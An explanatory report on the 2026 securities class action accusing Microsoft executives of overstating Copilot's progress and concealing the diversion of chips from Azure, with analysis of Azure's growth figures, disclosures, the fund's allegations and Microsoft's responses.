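# The 2026 shareholder lawsuit over Microsoft's AI claims and Azure growth

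## Microsoft's cloud and AI business, and the figures investors judge it by

On 12 June 2026 a Michigan pension fund sued Microsoft in the federal court in Seattle. The City of St. Clair Shores Police and Fire Retirement System's *Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* (2026) names the company and four executives as defendants, including the chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the chief financial officer, Amy Hood. The fund says they oversold Microsoft's progress in artificial intelligence, particularly its Copilot assistant, while hiding Copilot's problems and how these were hurting Azure, the company's cloud computing business. It wants to represent investors who bought shares between 1 May 2025 and 28 January 2026. The share price fell 10% the next day, Insurance Journal reported. The allegations are unproven. Microsoft rejects them and "stands by the integrity of its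 public statements", according to Windows Central's *Investors say Microsoft inflated Copilot's success and OpenAI partnership*.

### Azure, Copilot and the chips they share

Azure lets businesses run their software in Microsoft's data centres instead of on their own servers, and pay for the processing and storage they use. They can also rent AI models through an Azure service called Foundry. When Microsoft (2026) presented its results to analysts on 28 January, Nadella said Alaska Airlines was using Foundry to build a flight search that takes requests in ordinary language. Azure's main rivals are the cloud businesses of Amazon and Google. Reuters' *Microsoft reveals Azure cloud sales in reporting shift* (2026) put Azure's sales at $29.4 billion for the quarter to June 2026, behind Amazon's $42.2 billion and ahead of Google's $24.8 billion.

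Copilot is Microsoft's name for a family of AI assistants. GitHub Copilot helps programmers write code, Security Copilot helps security teams, and Dragon Copilot writes up doctors' notes. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the paid version for workplaces that use Microsoft's office software, matters most to the lawsuit.

The free and paid versions of Copilot differ mainly in what they can access. Anyone can use the consumer Copilot app to chat, search or shop. Microsoft 365 Copilot also works inside Word, Excel and PowerPoint, and it draws on an organisation's own documents, emails and meetings. Microsoft also offers an intermediate version, a workplace chat tool that needs no paid Copilot subscription. Nadella told analysts in January that this tool had several times as many users as the paid version. In the autumn of 2026, Microsoft merged its Copilot tools into what Nadella called one product experience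 for consumers and businesses, according to the *Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026).

Microsoft sells the workplace version of Copilot mostly by the seat, which is one user's paid subscription, whether or not that person ever uses it. When the advertising group Publicis bought more than 95,000 seats for nearly all its employees, they all counted toward Microsoft's total regardless of use. In January 2026 the company had 15 million paid Copilot seats and more than 450 million paid business subscriptions to Microsoft 365, or about one Copilot seat for every thirty subscriptions. By July the number of seats had passed 30 million, according to Techzine's *Microsoft will start disclosing Azure revenue*. Seats are also becoming a less complete measure of sales, because Microsoft now bills some Copilot work by usage on top of the subscription.

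Azure and Copilot run on the same machines, though customers see them as separate products. Both need GPUs, the processors that do the heavy arithmetic of AI models, and CPUs, the general-purpose processors found in any computer. "We have one pool", Nadella told analysts in October 2026. When that pool can't meet all the demand, Microsoft has to decide who gets less capacity.

On the January call, Hood had described how Microsoft allocates its capacity. The company first covers the growth of Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitHub Copilot, then supplies its own research and product teams, and Azure's customers get "the remainder". She suggested that investors read the Azure forecast as reflecting how much capacity Microsoft had chosen to allocate to Azure. Nadella defended the arrangement by saying that Microsoft did not want to "maximize just one business of ours" and was after the best long-term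 value across all of them.

A GPU adds to Azure's revenue when it serves an Azure customer, to a different revenue line when it runs Microsoft 365 Copilot, and to no revenue for the time being when a research team uses it. Azure's growth therefore depends partly on customers and partly on how Microsoft allocates its chips. The fund's case rests in part on that allocation. It alleges that Microsoft concealed, among other things, a need to divert GPUs and CPUs from Azure to improve Copilot, according to Levi & Korsinsky's *Class Action Lawsuit Filed* (2026).

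### The measures investors use

Microsoft's financial year begins on 1 July, so its second quarter of fiscal 2026 ran from October to December 2025. A simpler name for it is the December 2025 quarter.

Azure's growth rate compares its revenue in a quarter with its revenue in the same quarter a year earlier. Investors came to watch it closely partly because Microsoft published little else about the business for years, and partly because they use it to judge whether Microsoft is earning back what it spends on AI. On the January call, Keith Weiss, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, said that compared with what investors had expected, spending was growing faster and Azure perhaps a little more slowly. Hood replied that many investors were linking the spending directly to Azure's growth, and that some of the spending would show up elsewhere.

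The arithmetic is short. Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026) gives Azure's revenue for the September 2026 quarter as $33.17 billion, up 48%. Dividing by 1.48 gives the revenue of a year before:

33.17 ÷ 1.48 ≈ 22.4

One percentage point of growth is one hundredth of the revenue in the same quarter a year earlier, so a point was worth about $0.22 billion in the September 2026 quarter. This agrees with Microsoft's *Form 8-K* (2026), a 2 September filing of Azure's past quarterly revenue, which lists $22.384 billion for the September 2025 quarter.

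The same sum puts the quarter that set off the lawsuit in proportion. Azure's reported growth slipped from 40% in the September 2025 quarter to 39% in the December 2025 quarter. Its revenue did not fall. It rose, from $22.4 billion to $24.1 billion, but by slightly less in percentage terms than the quarter before when each is set against the previous year. A point of growth was then worth about $0.17 billion, in a quarter when Microsoft as a whole took in $81.3 billion. Even that overstates the change, because the published rates are rounded. Worked out from the dollar figures in the September filing, growth went from 39.7% to 39.2%, a difference of about half a point, or some $0.09 billion. (Those figures use a slightly narrower definition of Azure than the one in force in January.)

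Exchange rates complicate the comparison because Microsoft earns much of its money in other currencies, and when the dollar weakens, the same foreign sales convert into more dollars. A constant-currency growth rate removes this effect by converting the new quarter's foreign revenue at the old quarter's exchange rates. In the September 2025 quarter, total revenue rose from $65.6 billion to $77.7 billion, or 18%, but about $1 billion of the rise came from currency movements, and without them growth was 17% (Microsoft, 2025). Azure grew 40% that quarter, or 39% in constant currency.

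A difference of one percentage point matters in this dispute, and it is easy to confuse growth rates that include currency effects with those that exclude them. Insurance Journal, for instance, reported Azure's 39% growth in the December 2025 quarter alongside Microsoft's forecast of 37% to 38% for the next quarter. The 39% includes currency effects, but the forecast excludes them. Without currency effects, Azure grew 38% in the December 2025 quarter, so Microsoft was forecasting a slowdown of at most one point.

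Capital spending is money spent on long-lasting assets, which for Microsoft are mainly data centres and chips. It came to $37.5 billion in the December 2025 quarter, roughly two thirds of it for GPUs, CPUs and other equipment with a fairly short life. Microsoft spreads the price of a server over six years, so the spending reduces profit gradually. The total also includes finance leases, which are long-term rentals that accountants treat much like purchases. Microsoft counts a lease's full principal value when the lease begins, so a large data-centre lease that starts on 30 December rather than 2 January adds its entire value to the earlier quarter.

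Spending can also miss a forecast because of timing. Bishop (2026) reported in *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B, beating expectations* that spending was $45.2 billion in the September 2026 quarter, when Microsoft had forecast more than $50 billion. Hood attributed the difference to late deliveries of computing capacity from other companies and expected the missing capacity to arrive in the first half of 2027.

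A capacity constraint is a shortage of data-centre space, power or chips that prevents a cloud company from meeting all the demand for its services. If customers want to rent 1,000 GPUs and only 600 are free, the company earns revenue on 600. Microsoft added nearly a gigawatt of data-centre capacity in the December 2025 quarter, but Hood said that demand still exceeded supply. She said the same in October 2026, when Azure was growing at 48%. Growth can therefore slow or speed up during a capacity constraint, depending on how fast new capacity arrives and where the company puts it.

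The last measure is contracted backlog, the revenue that business customers have committed to but Microsoft has not yet recognised in its accounts. Microsoft calls it commercial remaining performance obligation. If a customer signs a three-year contract for $300 million and has used $100 million of it, the remaining $200 million is in the backlog. Microsoft's *Investor Metrics* lists the total as $392 billion in September 2025 and $625 billion three months later, after a very large order from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. By September 2026 it was $677 billion, according to Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results release. The figure covers office software and other business products as well as Azure, and only about 30% of it was due to become revenue within a year.

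### What Microsoft disclosed about Azure, and when

Amazon has published the revenue of its cloud business since 2015, and Google's parent, Alphabet, since 2020, according to TIKR's *Microsoft Prepares to Disclose Standalone Azure Cloud Revenues in Major Reporting Overhaul*. Microsoft gave investors Azure's growth rate but no dollar figure. Steve Ballmer, its former chief executive and by then a large shareholder, was among those who objected, calling in 2015 for more openness about the cloud figures, according to 杨's *微软财报大变革*, a report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn.

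Outsiders could estimate Azure's quarterly revenue from figures Microsoft published. The company reported the combined revenue of Azure and of the server software that customers run on their own premises, which was $30.9 billion in the December 2025 quarter, up from $23.6 billion a year earlier. It also reported that Azure had grown 39% and the server software 2%. Only one split of the year-earlier total fits those two rates, and it puts Azure's revenue for the December 2025 quarter at about $25.4 billion. Because Microsoft rounded both rates to the nearest whole point, the actual figure could be anywhere from about $25.0 billion to $25.7 billion. The estimate was precise enough to judge Azure's size, but not to check a one-point change in its growth rate, which would change revenue by less than a quarter of that range.

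From 2025 Microsoft also gave an approximate annual revenue total for Azure. It said that Azure had passed $75 billion in the year to June 2025, and that it had "surpassed $100 billion, up 41%" in the year to June 2026. The Wallstreetcn report gave growth of about 33%, which matches a rise from $75 billion to $100 billion. Microsoft did not say how far Azure had passed either milestone, so investors could not calculate the 41% from them. Those who bought shares in the period the lawsuit covers had rounded growth rates and, from the summer of 2025, one approximate total.

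On 2 September 2026, nearly three months after the fund sued, Microsoft announced that it would start publishing Azure's revenue every quarter and released the figures for the previous two years. The first regular earnings report to include Azure's revenue came on 28 October and covered the September 2026 quarter.

Microsoft also reduced its reporting segments from three to two at the same time. The old segments covered office and business software; Azure and servers; and Windows, games and search. The new "Agents and Infra" segment combines Azure with the office and business software, including Copilot, while "Devices and Consumer" includes Windows, Xbox and advertising. Nadella said the reason was that AI is "blurring the boundaries between our products".

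Microsoft narrowed what it counts as Azure, removing GitHub and other developer services, Security Copilot and its healthcare products, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft finally puts a dollar figure on Azure* (2026). The remaining business is closer to pure rental of computing. The change barely affects comparisons over time. Under the new definition, Azure grew 40% in the year to June 2026 instead of 41%, and the rounded growth rates for the September and December 2025 quarters did not change.

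Microsoft's new reporting structure gives investors a revenue figure for Azure but less detail about profit. Azure and Microsoft 365 Copilot used to sit in different segments, each with its own operating profit, so investors could see very roughly how the cloud business was faring apart from the office software business. In the December 2025 quarter, the segment containing Azure earned $13.9 billion and the one containing Copilot earned $20.6 billion. Both products now fall in one segment with one profit figure. Microsoft still does not publish Azure's profit margin or how OpenAI's commitments feed into Azure's revenue, as eWeek's *Microsoft to Report Azure Revenue Quarterly, but Margins Remain Undisclosed* pointed out. Its new list of measures for investors also leaves out Copilot's revenue.

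## The shareholders' case

The City of St. Clair Shores Police and Fire Retirement System is a small investor in Microsoft, which has more than 7.4 billion shares. The fund held 2,928 shares at the start of the class period, the nine months in which investors must have bought shares to be covered by the suit. It bought another 660 in October and November 2025 for about $342,000, at prices from $474.83 to $532.56. The case is large because the fund wants to represent everyone who bought shares during the class period.

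The fund sued Microsoft, Nadella (its chairman and chief executive), Hood, and two executives who worked more directly on Copilot. Jared Spataro was chief marketing officer for Microsoft's workplace AI products. Rajesh Jha ran the Experiences and Devices unit, which included Office, Windows and Microsoft 365 Copilot, according to AllMind's *Microsoft Corporation (MSFT) Presents at UBS Global Technology and AI Conference 2025*. In March 2026 Microsoft announced that Jha would retire after more than 35 years.

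The D&O Diary, a blog about securities lawsuits, called the suit a classic case of "AI washing", in which a company allegedly overstates its AI business.

### What the executives told investors

The fund challenges statements made between 30 April and 5 December 2025. It says they helped push the shares to a record of more than $550.

Microsoft published its results for the March 2025 quarter after the market closed on 30 April, so the class period begins on 1 May. Nadella told analysts that evening that hundreds of thousands of customers were using Microsoft 365 Copilot, three times as many as a year earlier, and that a record number had come back to buy more seats. Hood spoke of strong demand for the company's cloud and AI products. The fund also quotes Nadella saying that Microsoft was winning customers with "best-in-class AI capabilities", and it puts the phrase just before his remarks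 about Copilot. In the transcript that Microsoft (2025) published, the phrase comes after those remarks and describes Windows computers sold as Copilot+ PCs, rather than the workplace assistant at the centre of the suit.

On 30 July he said that the Copilot apps had passed 100 million monthly users across consumers and businesses. He said customers were adopting Microsoft 365 Copilot faster than any other new Microsoft 365 suite, and had added more seats in the latest quarter than in any other since its launch. He also described "strong usage intensity", citing the share of users who came back from week to week.

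Spataro spoke at a Goldman Sachs investor conference on 10 September. He said that 70% of the Fortune 500 were using Copilot "in a pretty extensive way", and that it could improve efficiency by 20% to 30%. When the interviewer asked how use of Copilot compared with his expectations, he replied that it was the fastest-growing Microsoft 365 product ever, which did not establish how much people were using it. The fund omits a more cautious remark from the same talk. According to the transcript in *Microsoft at Goldman Sachs Conference* (2025), Spataro saw "a huge delta" between what AI models could do and the value business customers were getting from them. He was talking about the industry in general, but the full interview would have given investors a less optimistic picture than the fund's excerpts do.

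The fund also quotes at length from the call of 29 October. Nadella said that more than 90% of the Fortune 500 now used Microsoft 365 Copilot and that the whole Copilot family had passed 150 million monthly users. He gave examples of large customers, including the accounting firm PwC, which had added 155,000 seats in the quarter. He said that tens of millions of people were using Chat, the workplace tool that needs no paid Copilot subscription, and that Microsoft would increase its AI capacity by more than 80% that year.

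According to the fund, Nadella called Copilot "best-in-class" on that call, based on outside tests. The transcript from Microsoft (2025) shows that he was describing only Agent Mode, a feature that drafts documents, spreadsheets and presentations from a single request.

On 2 December Jha told a conference held by the bank UBS that daily engagement with Copilot had more than doubled in each of the past two quarters. Asked about Gemini, Google's rival assistant, he said that Copilot's advantage was its knowledge of a customer's emails, meetings and documents. He said other assistants reached that material through connectors, which he compared to drinking through a thin straw, and that customers who had tried both found a "very significant and growing" gap. The fund reads this as a claim that Copilot consistently outperformed its rivals. For general tasks such as writing and making images, Jha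 promised only that Copilot would be competitive.

Microsoft held its annual shareholders' meeting three days later. Nadella praised "major advances in AI innovation" across the Copilot family, and Hood credited Windows with "best in class AI capabilities". Callie August, a Copilot director whom the fund did not sue, said the assistant did more than retrieve a customer's work data and "actually understands it". Nadella said of data centres that Microsoft was "obviously at scale and building out rapidly". The fund had made its last purchase on 24 November, so nothing the executives said in December can have affected the price it paid, but other investors in the proposed class bought shares after those remarks.

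During these seven months, the executives gave investors many figures about Copilot, but not the total number of paid seats. Some of those figures were not very informative. The Fortune 500 figure, for example, would count a company with 100,000 employees and 500 Copilot seats the same as one that had bought a seat for every employee. Microsoft first disclosed the total, 15 million, on 28 January 2026. The strongest part of the fund's case is that investors heard for months that adoption was setting records but had no total to compare with that claim.

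### The four facts the fund says they left out

The fund does not allege that Microsoft invented its user counts or growth rates. It alleges that the executives made a misleading picture out of them by leaving out four facts, which they knew or recklessly disregarded:

1. Copilot had serious problems with its branding, ease of use, computing capacity and access to customers' data. Its different versions worked poorly together, and so did the teams behind them.
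2. Microsoft's own leading AI model ranked well below competitors' models on a number of tests.
3. Microsoft needed to spend billions of dollars more, and to divert GPUs and CPUs from profitable Azure work, to make Copilot more competitive and expand its AI research.
4. As a result, Microsoft had failed to turn a significant share of its business users into paying Copilot customers, and Copilot was losing ground to rivals at an increasing rate.

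The fund's lawyers worked from Microsoft's filings and public remarks, analysts' notes and news reports. They relied most on a *Wall Street Journal* article of 3 February 2026, for which the newspaper spoke to current and former Microsoft employees. The fund cites no confidential witnesses or internal documents of its own, but its lawyers expect to find more evidence if the case reaches discovery, the stage at which each side can demand documents and testimony from the other.

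| Alleged omission | What Microsoft disclosed | What the press and analysts reported | What the fund infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot's problems | In June 2026 a finance executive said the product was "way different" from 90 days before | Users and employees described confusing branding, versions that did not fit together and divided teams | The problems were already serious when the executives praised Copilot |
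| Low ranking of Microsoft's own model | Nothing that the fund cites | One sentence in the *Journal* article | The model already ranked low during the class period |
| Extra spending and diverted chips | Capital spending of $37.5 billion in one quarter, and Hood's account of how Microsoft allocated chips | Analysts linked Copilot's troubles to Azure's growth | Microsoft was trying to rescue Copilot and had known of the need for some time |
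| Few paying users and a falling share | 15 million paid seats | Surveys found users moving to rival assistants | Copilot's flaws caused the low sales, and the executives knew it |

The evidence is thinnest for the second allegation. The *Journal* described the model's ranking in the present tense, a week after the class period ended, and the passage that the fund quotes names neither the model nor the tests. A low-ranked Microsoft model would not necessarily have made Copilot worse, because, as the fund itself says, Microsoft first built the assistant on OpenAI's technology and later added models from Anthropic, another AI developer. Oddly, the fund does not challenge Nadella's statement on the October call that Microsoft's new MAI models for text, voice and images had "debuted among the top on the industry leaderboards", though the ranking would contradict that statement more directly than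 any other.

Microsoft's own figures give the third allegation a firmer basis. Capital spending came to $72.4 billion in the six months to December 2025, compared with $88.2 billion in the whole of the previous financial year. But in October, Hood had already said that demand for Azure exceeded supply and that Microsoft was buying GPUs and CPUs for Azure's customers, its own applications and its researchers, according to Microsoft's transcript. The shortage and the three competing uses for the chips were therefore public, so the most Microsoft could have concealed was how much capacity Azure was giving up, and why.

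### How Copilot's weakness could slow Azure

A disappointing office assistant does not by itself explain slower growth in a cloud business, so the fund has to connect the two. It alleges that Copilot was flawed, that too few customers bought it and that some users preferred rival products. In the fund's account, Microsoft responded by putting more money, research and chips into Copilot. Those chips came from the same pool that serves Azure's customers, so Microsoft had less computing power to rent out and Azure grew more slowly than it could have. Investors had bought shares at prices that assumed both businesses would succeed, and they lost money when the January results showed problems in both.

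The complaint puts the steps in a slightly different order. The fund lists low sales as a result of the other three facts, including the diversion of chips, although the diversion was supposedly Microsoft's attempt to fix low sales. Both can be true if low sales led to the diversion, which then contributed to further low sales. Analysts at Melius Research described a similar cycle, which they called a "no-win situation", in a note of 11 February 2026 that the fund quotes. They expected rivals' improvements to keep making Copilot look behind, which would force Microsoft to spend more on it, "consuming the upside in Azure".

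Microsoft has confirmed that it allocates chips between Azure and Copilot. It has not said that it favoured Copilot because Copilot was failing, so the fund has to infer that motive. Hood's description of covering Copilot's growth first would also fit a product that was gaining customers, and Azure would get fewer chips in either case. To support its version, the fund would need evidence of why Microsoft made the choice, such as planning documents showing that the extra chips were meant to fix Copilot.

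But the fund also quotes a passage from the *Journal* article in which Azure customers came ahead of Microsoft's own AI work. According to the newspaper, Microsoft was rationing server time for the teams training its own models so that OpenAI and other Azure customers would have enough. Microsoft may have put Azure ahead of model training and Copilot ahead of both, or it may have changed its priorities over time. The fund does not reconcile the two accounts.

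The fund also overstates how weak Azure's result was. It claims that growth "slowed suddenly" and fell below analysts' expectations in the December 2025 quarter, but Stempel wrote in his Reuters report on the suit that the 39% growth rate met analysts' forecasts. The fund's claim about capital spending is better supported, since spending exceeded the $34.3 billion that Stempel gave as the analysts' projection.

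### Warnings about things that had already happened

US public companies have to tell investors about known trends that are reasonably likely to affect their revenue, and about the main risks of owning their shares. The fund alleges that Microsoft violated both requirements by leaving Copilot's problems and slow adoption out of its regular filings.

The fund also argues that Microsoft's risk warnings were misleading because they presented an existing problem as a possibility. Microsoft warned that poor AI development or deployment "could" lead to incidents, including products "not working as intended". The fund says Copilot was already not working as intended by then.

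This depends on how closely the warning matches the alleged problem. The warning the fund quotes is about incidents that put people off AI or harm them. An assistant that cannot carry out an ordinary request arguably falls under "not working as intended". Slow sales and customers who prefer Gemini fit much less well, and investors would probably have cared about those facts most.

### What the executives knew

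Securities fraud requires scienter, which means an intent to deceive or deliberate recklessness. The fund therefore has to show what the executives knew when they spoke, and it has no inside sources. Part of its argument is that the four defendants held senior posts, had access to confidential information and could control what Microsoft told the public. The same is true of senior executives at almost any company, so the fund also tries to show that these four were personally dealing with Copilot's problems.

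The shareholders' best evidence is a frustrated email that Nadella sent Jha in about early 2025, according to people who described it to the *Journal*. Nadella had asked the workplace version of Copilot for help with a public webpage he was viewing in Microsoft's Edge browser, and it could not help. If the account and its rough date are right, both men knew of a specific fault before the class period began. The *Journal* also reported that Microsoft's own customer surveys had found people confused by the many versions of Copilot. One failed request does not show that they knew customers were leaving, but the surveys suggest that the company knew the trouble went beyond one executive's bad experience.

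The fund says that all four executives were personally involved in finding and fixing Copilot's problems, but the passages it quotes from the *Journal* mention only Nadella and Jha. For the executives as a group, it cites Mat McBride, a Microsoft finance executive who said in June 2026 that the company's most senior leaders and its board had overseen the expansion of its data centres. His statement is useful evidence that the executives knew about the spending, but little evidence that Hood or Spataro knew Copilot was frustrating its users.

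The fund cites Nadella's share sales as evidence of a motive. He sold more than $75 million of Microsoft stock during the class period at prices above $500 a share, and the fund calls the sales suspicious because they exceeded his sales in each of the three previous years. The fund describes no sales by the other three.

The sale was as large as the fund says. Nadella (2025), in *Statement of Changes in Beneficial Ownership*, reported selling 149,205 shares on 3 September 2025, worth about $75.3 million at the prices he listed. The fund does not mention that, according to the same filing, he sold them under a trading plan adopted on 7 March 2025, eight weeks before the class period began. Executives use such plans to arrange sales in advance, so that what they learn later does not influence the timing.

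Nadella also did not reduce his overall stake that week. The day before the sale, he had received 308,870 shares from a three-year performance award, and about 122,000 of them went back to Microsoft, normally to cover tax. After the sale he directly held 790,852 shares, about 37,000 more than before the award.

Whether the 2025 sale looks unusual depends on which years it is compared with. In September 2024 Nadella sold 78,353 shares for about $32 million, also under a pre-arranged plan, according to a filing reproduced by FinancialReports. The 2025 sale was more than twice as large in dollars. But the fund's three-year comparison goes back only to May 2022. It leaves out a far bigger sale six months earlier, when Nadella sold about $285 million of stock shortly before Washington State introduced a capital gains tax, according to Hou (2021) in *Microsoft’s CEO sold more than half of his shares*.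 He sold again on 1 September 2026, after the fund had sued, at about $501 a share and under another pre-arranged plan, according to InsiderTrades' *Microsoft (NASDAQ:MSFT) CEO Sells $43,388,826.50 in Stock*. He has therefore sold shares in the first days of September three years in a row, which looks more like a routine than a response to bad news.

The trading plan weakens the allegation but does not disprove it. Nadella adopted the plan around the time the *Journal* says he emailed Jha, so the fund could still ask what he knew about Copilot when he arranged the sale. The fund does not raise this in its complaint, and it cites no evidence that he expected the share price to fall.

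## Microsoft's answer, and the critics who blame strategy rather than deceit

Microsoft has said little about the lawsuit. On 15 June 2026, three days after the fund sued, the company called the claims "without merit", according to Reuters' *Microsoft sued by shareholders over expenses, cloud business, AI* (2026). Its fullest response was an email to the payments news site PYMNTS, quoted in *Microsoft Faces Shareholder Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Spending Cover-Up*. A spokesperson wrote that Microsoft was "aware of the complaint" and would "vigorously defend itself in court". The email did not address any particular allegation.

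Microsoft's fuller answer has to come from Nadella and Hood's quarterly earnings calls with analysts. Several of these took place before the fund sued, so they are explanations for investors, not a legal defence. They show what Microsoft had told the market about its shortage of computing power and why it thought Azure should share the chips.

### The warnings of October 2025

The best evidence that Microsoft did not hide the shortage comes from the call of 29 October 2025, three months before the share price fell. Hood told analysts that demand exceeded supply and that the company had been short of capacity for many quarters. "I thought we were going to catch up. We are not", she said, according to Microsoft's transcript. She expected to be "capacity constrained through at least the end of our fiscal year" (June 2026).

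Hood also forecast the slowdown. Azure had just grown 39% in constant currency, and she expected growth of about 37% in the December 2025 quarter. It actually grew 38%. Growth therefore slowed by less than Microsoft had told investors to expect, which is hard to reconcile with the fund's claim that it "slowed suddenly".

Hood was less precise about capital spending. It had been $34.9 billion in the September 2025 quarter, and she said it would rise in the next one and grow faster over the full financial year than it had the year before. She gave no dollar figure. The $34.3 billion that analysts projected for the December quarter would have meant a small fall, the opposite of what Hood had said. (Some of them may have been counting leases differently.)

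Still, investors had some reason to complain about the size of the increases. Microsoft had predicted it would spend $30 billion in the September quarter but spent almost $5 billion more, according to Directions on Microsoft (2025), an independent firm that follows the company.

The most important exchange for the lawsuit came near the end of the October call, when Deutsche Bank analyst Brad Zelnick asked how much revenue the shortage was costing Azure and whether customers might take their work elsewhere. Hood said she could not give an exact number, but that Azure "probably does bear most of the revenue impact". She said Microsoft 365 Copilot, GitHub and security products came first because customers were buying and using more of them, and that Microsoft's researchers and product engineers also had priority. "And yes, it does impact Azure directly", she said. She did not say whether customers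 were leaving.

This answer weakens one of the fund's main allegations, that Microsoft concealed a need to divert chips from Azure to Copilot and research. Hood had described the same priorities three months before 28 January 2026, when the fund says she revealed the diversion. The fund quotes Nadella at length from the October call but leaves out Hood's reply to Zelnick.

The press reported the warning at the time. Two days after the call, Foley (2025) put the shortage and its expected duration in the headline of *Microsoft Q1 FY'26 earnings*. CIO Dive, a trade publication for technology managers, quoted Hood as saying that Microsoft had "been short in Azure" and had been clear about it.

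The October warning does have two gaps. It came six months into the class period, too late for anyone who bought shares between May and late October, though the fund itself was still buying almost four weeks after the call. Hood also presented Copilot's demand for the chips as a sign of success and said nothing on the call to suggest the fund's explanation, that the product was falling behind. Whether her disclosures are enough to defeat the fraud claim is a question for the court.

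### Why Microsoft did not put Azure first

Hood said in January that Azure would have grown by more than 40% if it had received all the newest GPUs. But Microsoft's executives argue that the company should not manage its chips to maximise Azure's growth rate.

Nadella based his version on lifetime value, the profit a company expects from a customer over the whole relationship. According to Microsoft's transcript, he told analysts in January that winning an Azure customer was "super important to us", but so was winning a customer for Microsoft 365 Copilot, GitHub Copilot or the medical assistant Dragon Copilot.

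As a hypothetical example, suppose a block of computing power earns $1,000 a month in profit from an Azure customer who stays for two years, or $24,000 in all. The same block could instead earn $600 a month from Copilot customers who stay for five years, or $36,000. Microsoft would do better to choose Copilot, even though Azure's growth would look worse in the meantime. But if the Copilot customers left after three years, they would bring in only $21,600, and Azure would have been the better choice.

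Nadella's argument therefore depends on Copilot keeping its customers, which the fund disputes. Microsoft has not given investors the figures they would need to do this calculation for Copilot and Azure.

The company's accounts offer only indirect support. In the December 2025 quarter, the segment that included Copilot made 60 cents of operating profit per dollar of revenue, and the segment that included Azure made 42 cents. But the Copilot segment also contained Word, Excel and the rest of Microsoft's office software, a mature and very profitable business. Hood said growing use of Copilot was holding back the segment's gross margin. These figures explain why Microsoft wants to protect its office customers, but they cannot show whether Microsoft earns more from a chip by running Copilot on it than by using it for Azure.

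Microsoft turned down some Azure business for reasons unrelated to Copilot. On the October call, Goldman Sachs analyst Kash Rangan mentioned talk that a rival cloud company had taken work that was "rightfully Microsoft's". Nadella replied that Microsoft declined some customers it could have served. He did not want too much demand from one customer or in one location, and he wanted customers who would buy ordinary computing and storage as well as AI chips. If all the demand was for a single service, he said, it was "not a long-term business we want to be in". The fund's account of Azure's slower growth leaves out this policy, which would have limited Azure even if Copilot had succeeded.

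To justify giving chips to researchers, Nadella said in January that "compute is also R&D", meaning that computing power is itself a research expense. Hood said much of the recent improvement in Microsoft's products had come from giving GPUs to the AI specialists the company had been hiring.

Engineers can also reduce how much computing capacity Copilot takes from Azure. In January Nadella said that Microsoft's machines could do 50% more work than before when running OpenAI's models for Copilot. At that rate, a task that had needed 150 GPUs would need 100, freeing 50 for other work. Hood said that efficiency gains of this kind had allowed Microsoft to move some capacity to Azure during the December 2025 quarter, the one that set off the lawsuit, and to earn revenue from it before the quarter ended. She did not say how much.

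Hood kept to the same policy after the share price fell. On 29 April 2026 she said that Microsoft was still balancing Azure against "other high ROI [return on investment] priorities": its own applications, research and the replacement of old servers. She now expected the shortage to last at least through 2026 and said that the pressure between Microsoft's own products and Azure's customers would continue, according to Microsoft's transcript.

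On 29 July, on the first results call after the fund sued, the executives described Microsoft's mix of businesses as a form of insurance. Mark Moerdler, an analyst at Bernstein, asked what would happen if the industry built too many data centres. Hood said that Microsoft could slow its purchases of chips, the largest part of its spending, and that its own large applications business could use the capacity alongside Azure, according to Microsoft's transcript. Nadella said that everyone was reading about 1873, the year an American railway boom ended in a financial panic, and that Microsoft had to "run an efficient railroad". None of the six analysts who asked questions brought up the lawsuit.

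### Microsoft's defence of Copilot

Microsoft has mostly defended Copilot's quality by pointing to how quickly the product is improving. Nadella told analysts in January that Microsoft 365 Copilot's accuracy and speed were "unmatched" when it worked with a company's own information, and that its answers had improved more in the December quarter than in any previous quarter.

On 2 June 2026, at a conference held by the investment bank Evercore, an interviewer asked Mat McBride, the finance chief for Microsoft's commercial products and infrastructure, about a "perception that Copilot's not delivering what people want". McBride said that Microsoft had improved the product rapidly over the past year and had launched "625 new features", according to the City of St. Clair Shores Police and Fire Retirement System, which quotes the interview in its complaint. He added that Copilot was "way different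 than it was 90 days ago".

His answer helps both sides a little. Microsoft can cite it as evidence that the chips and money it gave Copilot produced results, although a count of features does not show whether they work well or anyone wanted them. The fund can cite it as a sign that the product needed a lot of work. But software companies often boast about how much they have changed, and McBride did not say that Copilot had been poor in 2025. He was comparing it with its state in early March 2026, more than a month after the class period ended.

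Sales are stronger evidence for Microsoft. Paid seats doubled between January and July 2026, and had passed 20 million by April. According to *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026), Nadella said in October 2026 that the number of customers paying for Copilot by usage had grown by more than 75% in a quarter. That percentage is less impressive than it sounds, because Microsoft had added usage billing to its workplace subscriptions only in July. All of this growth came after the class period. It suggests that investing in Copilot was reasonable, but it doesn't show that the executives described the product fairly in 2025.

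### The analysts who blame the strategy

Melius Research, an investment research firm, accepted much of the shareholders' account of the business, but it doesn't accuse anyone of lying in the passages the fund quotes. The "no-win situation" in its February note was a strategic choice between letting Copilot fall behind and using up computing power that Azure could have sold.

Melius's prediction looks too gloomy so far. Azure grew 43% in the June 2026 quarter and 48% in the September quarter, while Copilot also gained customers. Hood attributed the June quarter's result largely to efficiency gains and to getting new machines running sooner. She also credited higher spending on GitHub Copilot, which Microsoft still counted as part of Azure at the time.

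A milder version of the Melius argument still holds, because Microsoft remained short of capacity in October 2026. But the spiral Melius feared, in which Copilot's needs would consume Azure's gains, has not happened.

Other analysts worried more about the size of the spending than about who got the chips. Hood said on an April call that Microsoft would invest about $190 billion in calendar 2026. That was $37 billion more than analysts had expected, according to a Bank of America estimate cited in the fund's complaint. Moerdler told her on the same call that "a bit of a disconnect" between spending growth and revenue growth was making investors nervous. He was asking when Microsoft would recoup the money, and he did not suggest that the company had misled anyone.

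Keith Weiss of Morgan Stanley, who had voiced investors' doubts about the spending in January, also tried to estimate what it should produce. Using revenue per megawatt of data-centre capacity, he argued that forecasts for Azure's AI business could fall behind the capacity Microsoft planned to build, according to WinBuzzer's *Microsoft Shareholder Suit Targets Azure Growth, AI Costs*. Such a gap could mean that the forecasts were too cautious, or that Microsoft would use much of the new capacity for Copilot and research, in which case Azure's revenue would never catch up with the building programme.

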